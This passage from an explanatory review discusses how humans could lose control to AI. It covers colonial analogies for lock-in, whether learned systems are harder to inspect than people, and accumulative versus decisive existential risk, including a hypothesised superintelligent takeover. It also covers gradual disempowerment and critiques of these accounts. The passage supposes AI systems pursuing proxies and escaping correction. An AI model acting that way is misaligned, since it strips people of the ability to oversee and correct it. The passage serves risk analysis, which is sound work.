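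The colonisation of New Zealand is the closest match, and Shah found it a surprisingly good fit. Individual Māori tribes gained from selling land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made people better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep control.

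These cases show that each mechanism can operate, but Clarke calls them far from decisive. In all three, people lost control of something, and Clarke suggests that later work should look for cases where the same pressures existed and people recovered. Without those, nobody can estimate how often the pressures end in lock-in. The British settlers also had their own plans for the land before any Māori tried to resist, whereas a learned system might never develop comparable aims.

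Even a permanent loss of control might not make life worse. Clarke lists possible outcomes that range from humanity's slow extinction to a world much better than today's, in which AI systems pursue proxies that people had time to improve.

### Are learned systems harder to inspect than people?

Discovering a failure in time depends partly on how well outsiders can understand the system. Clarke argued that people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught, as the police commanders who manipulated CompStat eventually were, but that learned systems are harder to interpret.

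Shah replied that machine-learning systems are much easier to interpret than people, so replacing individuals with them shouldn't make much difference. Replacing a whole institution with a single system might make a difference, because investigators can question an institution's staff separately and read what they wrote to one another. Shah expects systems to replace individuals while there is still time to prevent lock-in.

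Another commenter, Ofer, objected that even replacing one person can hide the reasons for a decision. A newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. Shah thought that future systems would probably communicate in ordinary language, and that organisations would still divide work into separate parts. Clarke agreed that the scenario is closer to replacing people than to replacing institutions, but suspected that competition would favour designs that are harder to interpret.

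Engineers can run a fixed policy a thousand times on the same traffic, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with a police commander. But experience with real systems suggests that access to the system matters as much as the technology. Obermeyer and colleagues had enough access to explain the health algorithm's bias, while officials in Arkansas couldn't explain their own system's decisions.

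### Harm with no single system to switch off

Correcting one learner may do little good if the harm comes from many systems together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a single sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe.

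Accumulating harm leads to collapse, as the hypothesis predicts, only if repairs fail to keep pace. Suppose, for illustration, that a society's resilience starts at 100, disruptions remove 6 points a year and repairs restore 4. After 30 years its resilience is 40, and a 40-point shock that it could have survived at the start would make it collapse. If repairs restored all 6 points, resilience would stay at 100 and the society would survive the same shock in any year.

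Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations reinforce one another. In this scenario, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Her diagram shows temporary recoveries, but resilience declines overall. The thought experiment describes a possible route to disaster but doesn't estimate how fast society would repair the damage.

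*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and spread across many systems. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and makes sure that people's needs are met, so rolling back one policy wouldn't be enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. Wages have accounted for about 60% of US output for more than a century, governments need taxes from workers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI does the work and staffs the security forces, and taxes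 come from its owners' profits, that second reason to treat people well disappears.

Their evidence includes *rentier states*, countries whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is useful, but these governments still need people to run their offices and armies, so it can't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

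Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only the second would be obvious from people's living standards. Economic growth could hide the first, much as a rising average speed can hide a car stuck on an on-ramp.

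Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not be able to correct another. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so a policy meant to make up for their lost economic power would reduce their political power. To detect the change early, they propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These outcome metrics for a whole society could reveal a gradual loss of human influence, but they would not make it reversible.

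The main criticism, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that both accounts include feedback that worsens the risks but none that restrains them. Jedlička argues that both leave out how the public might resist in the meantime, although workers have often fought disruptive technology, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811–1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread uniformly and expects the results to vary from place to place, because the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions.

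The criticism is fair about the direction of both arguments, but it somewhat overstates what they omit. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress protests. Resistance has also had mixed results. Critics have helped to end many individual public systems, but the Luddites didn't stop the spread of machines. Jedlička doesn't predict a peaceful correction either, and thinks expectations about AI could themselves set off major social conflict.

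Lock-in can also happen with technology that does nothing to prevent its own replacement. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one the standard. Changing it now would mean replacing track and trains across the country, even if a different width would be better. A city that builds its sensors, maintenance contracts and staff training around one supplier's traffic controller could find that controller similarly hard to replace, even if it were easy to switch off.
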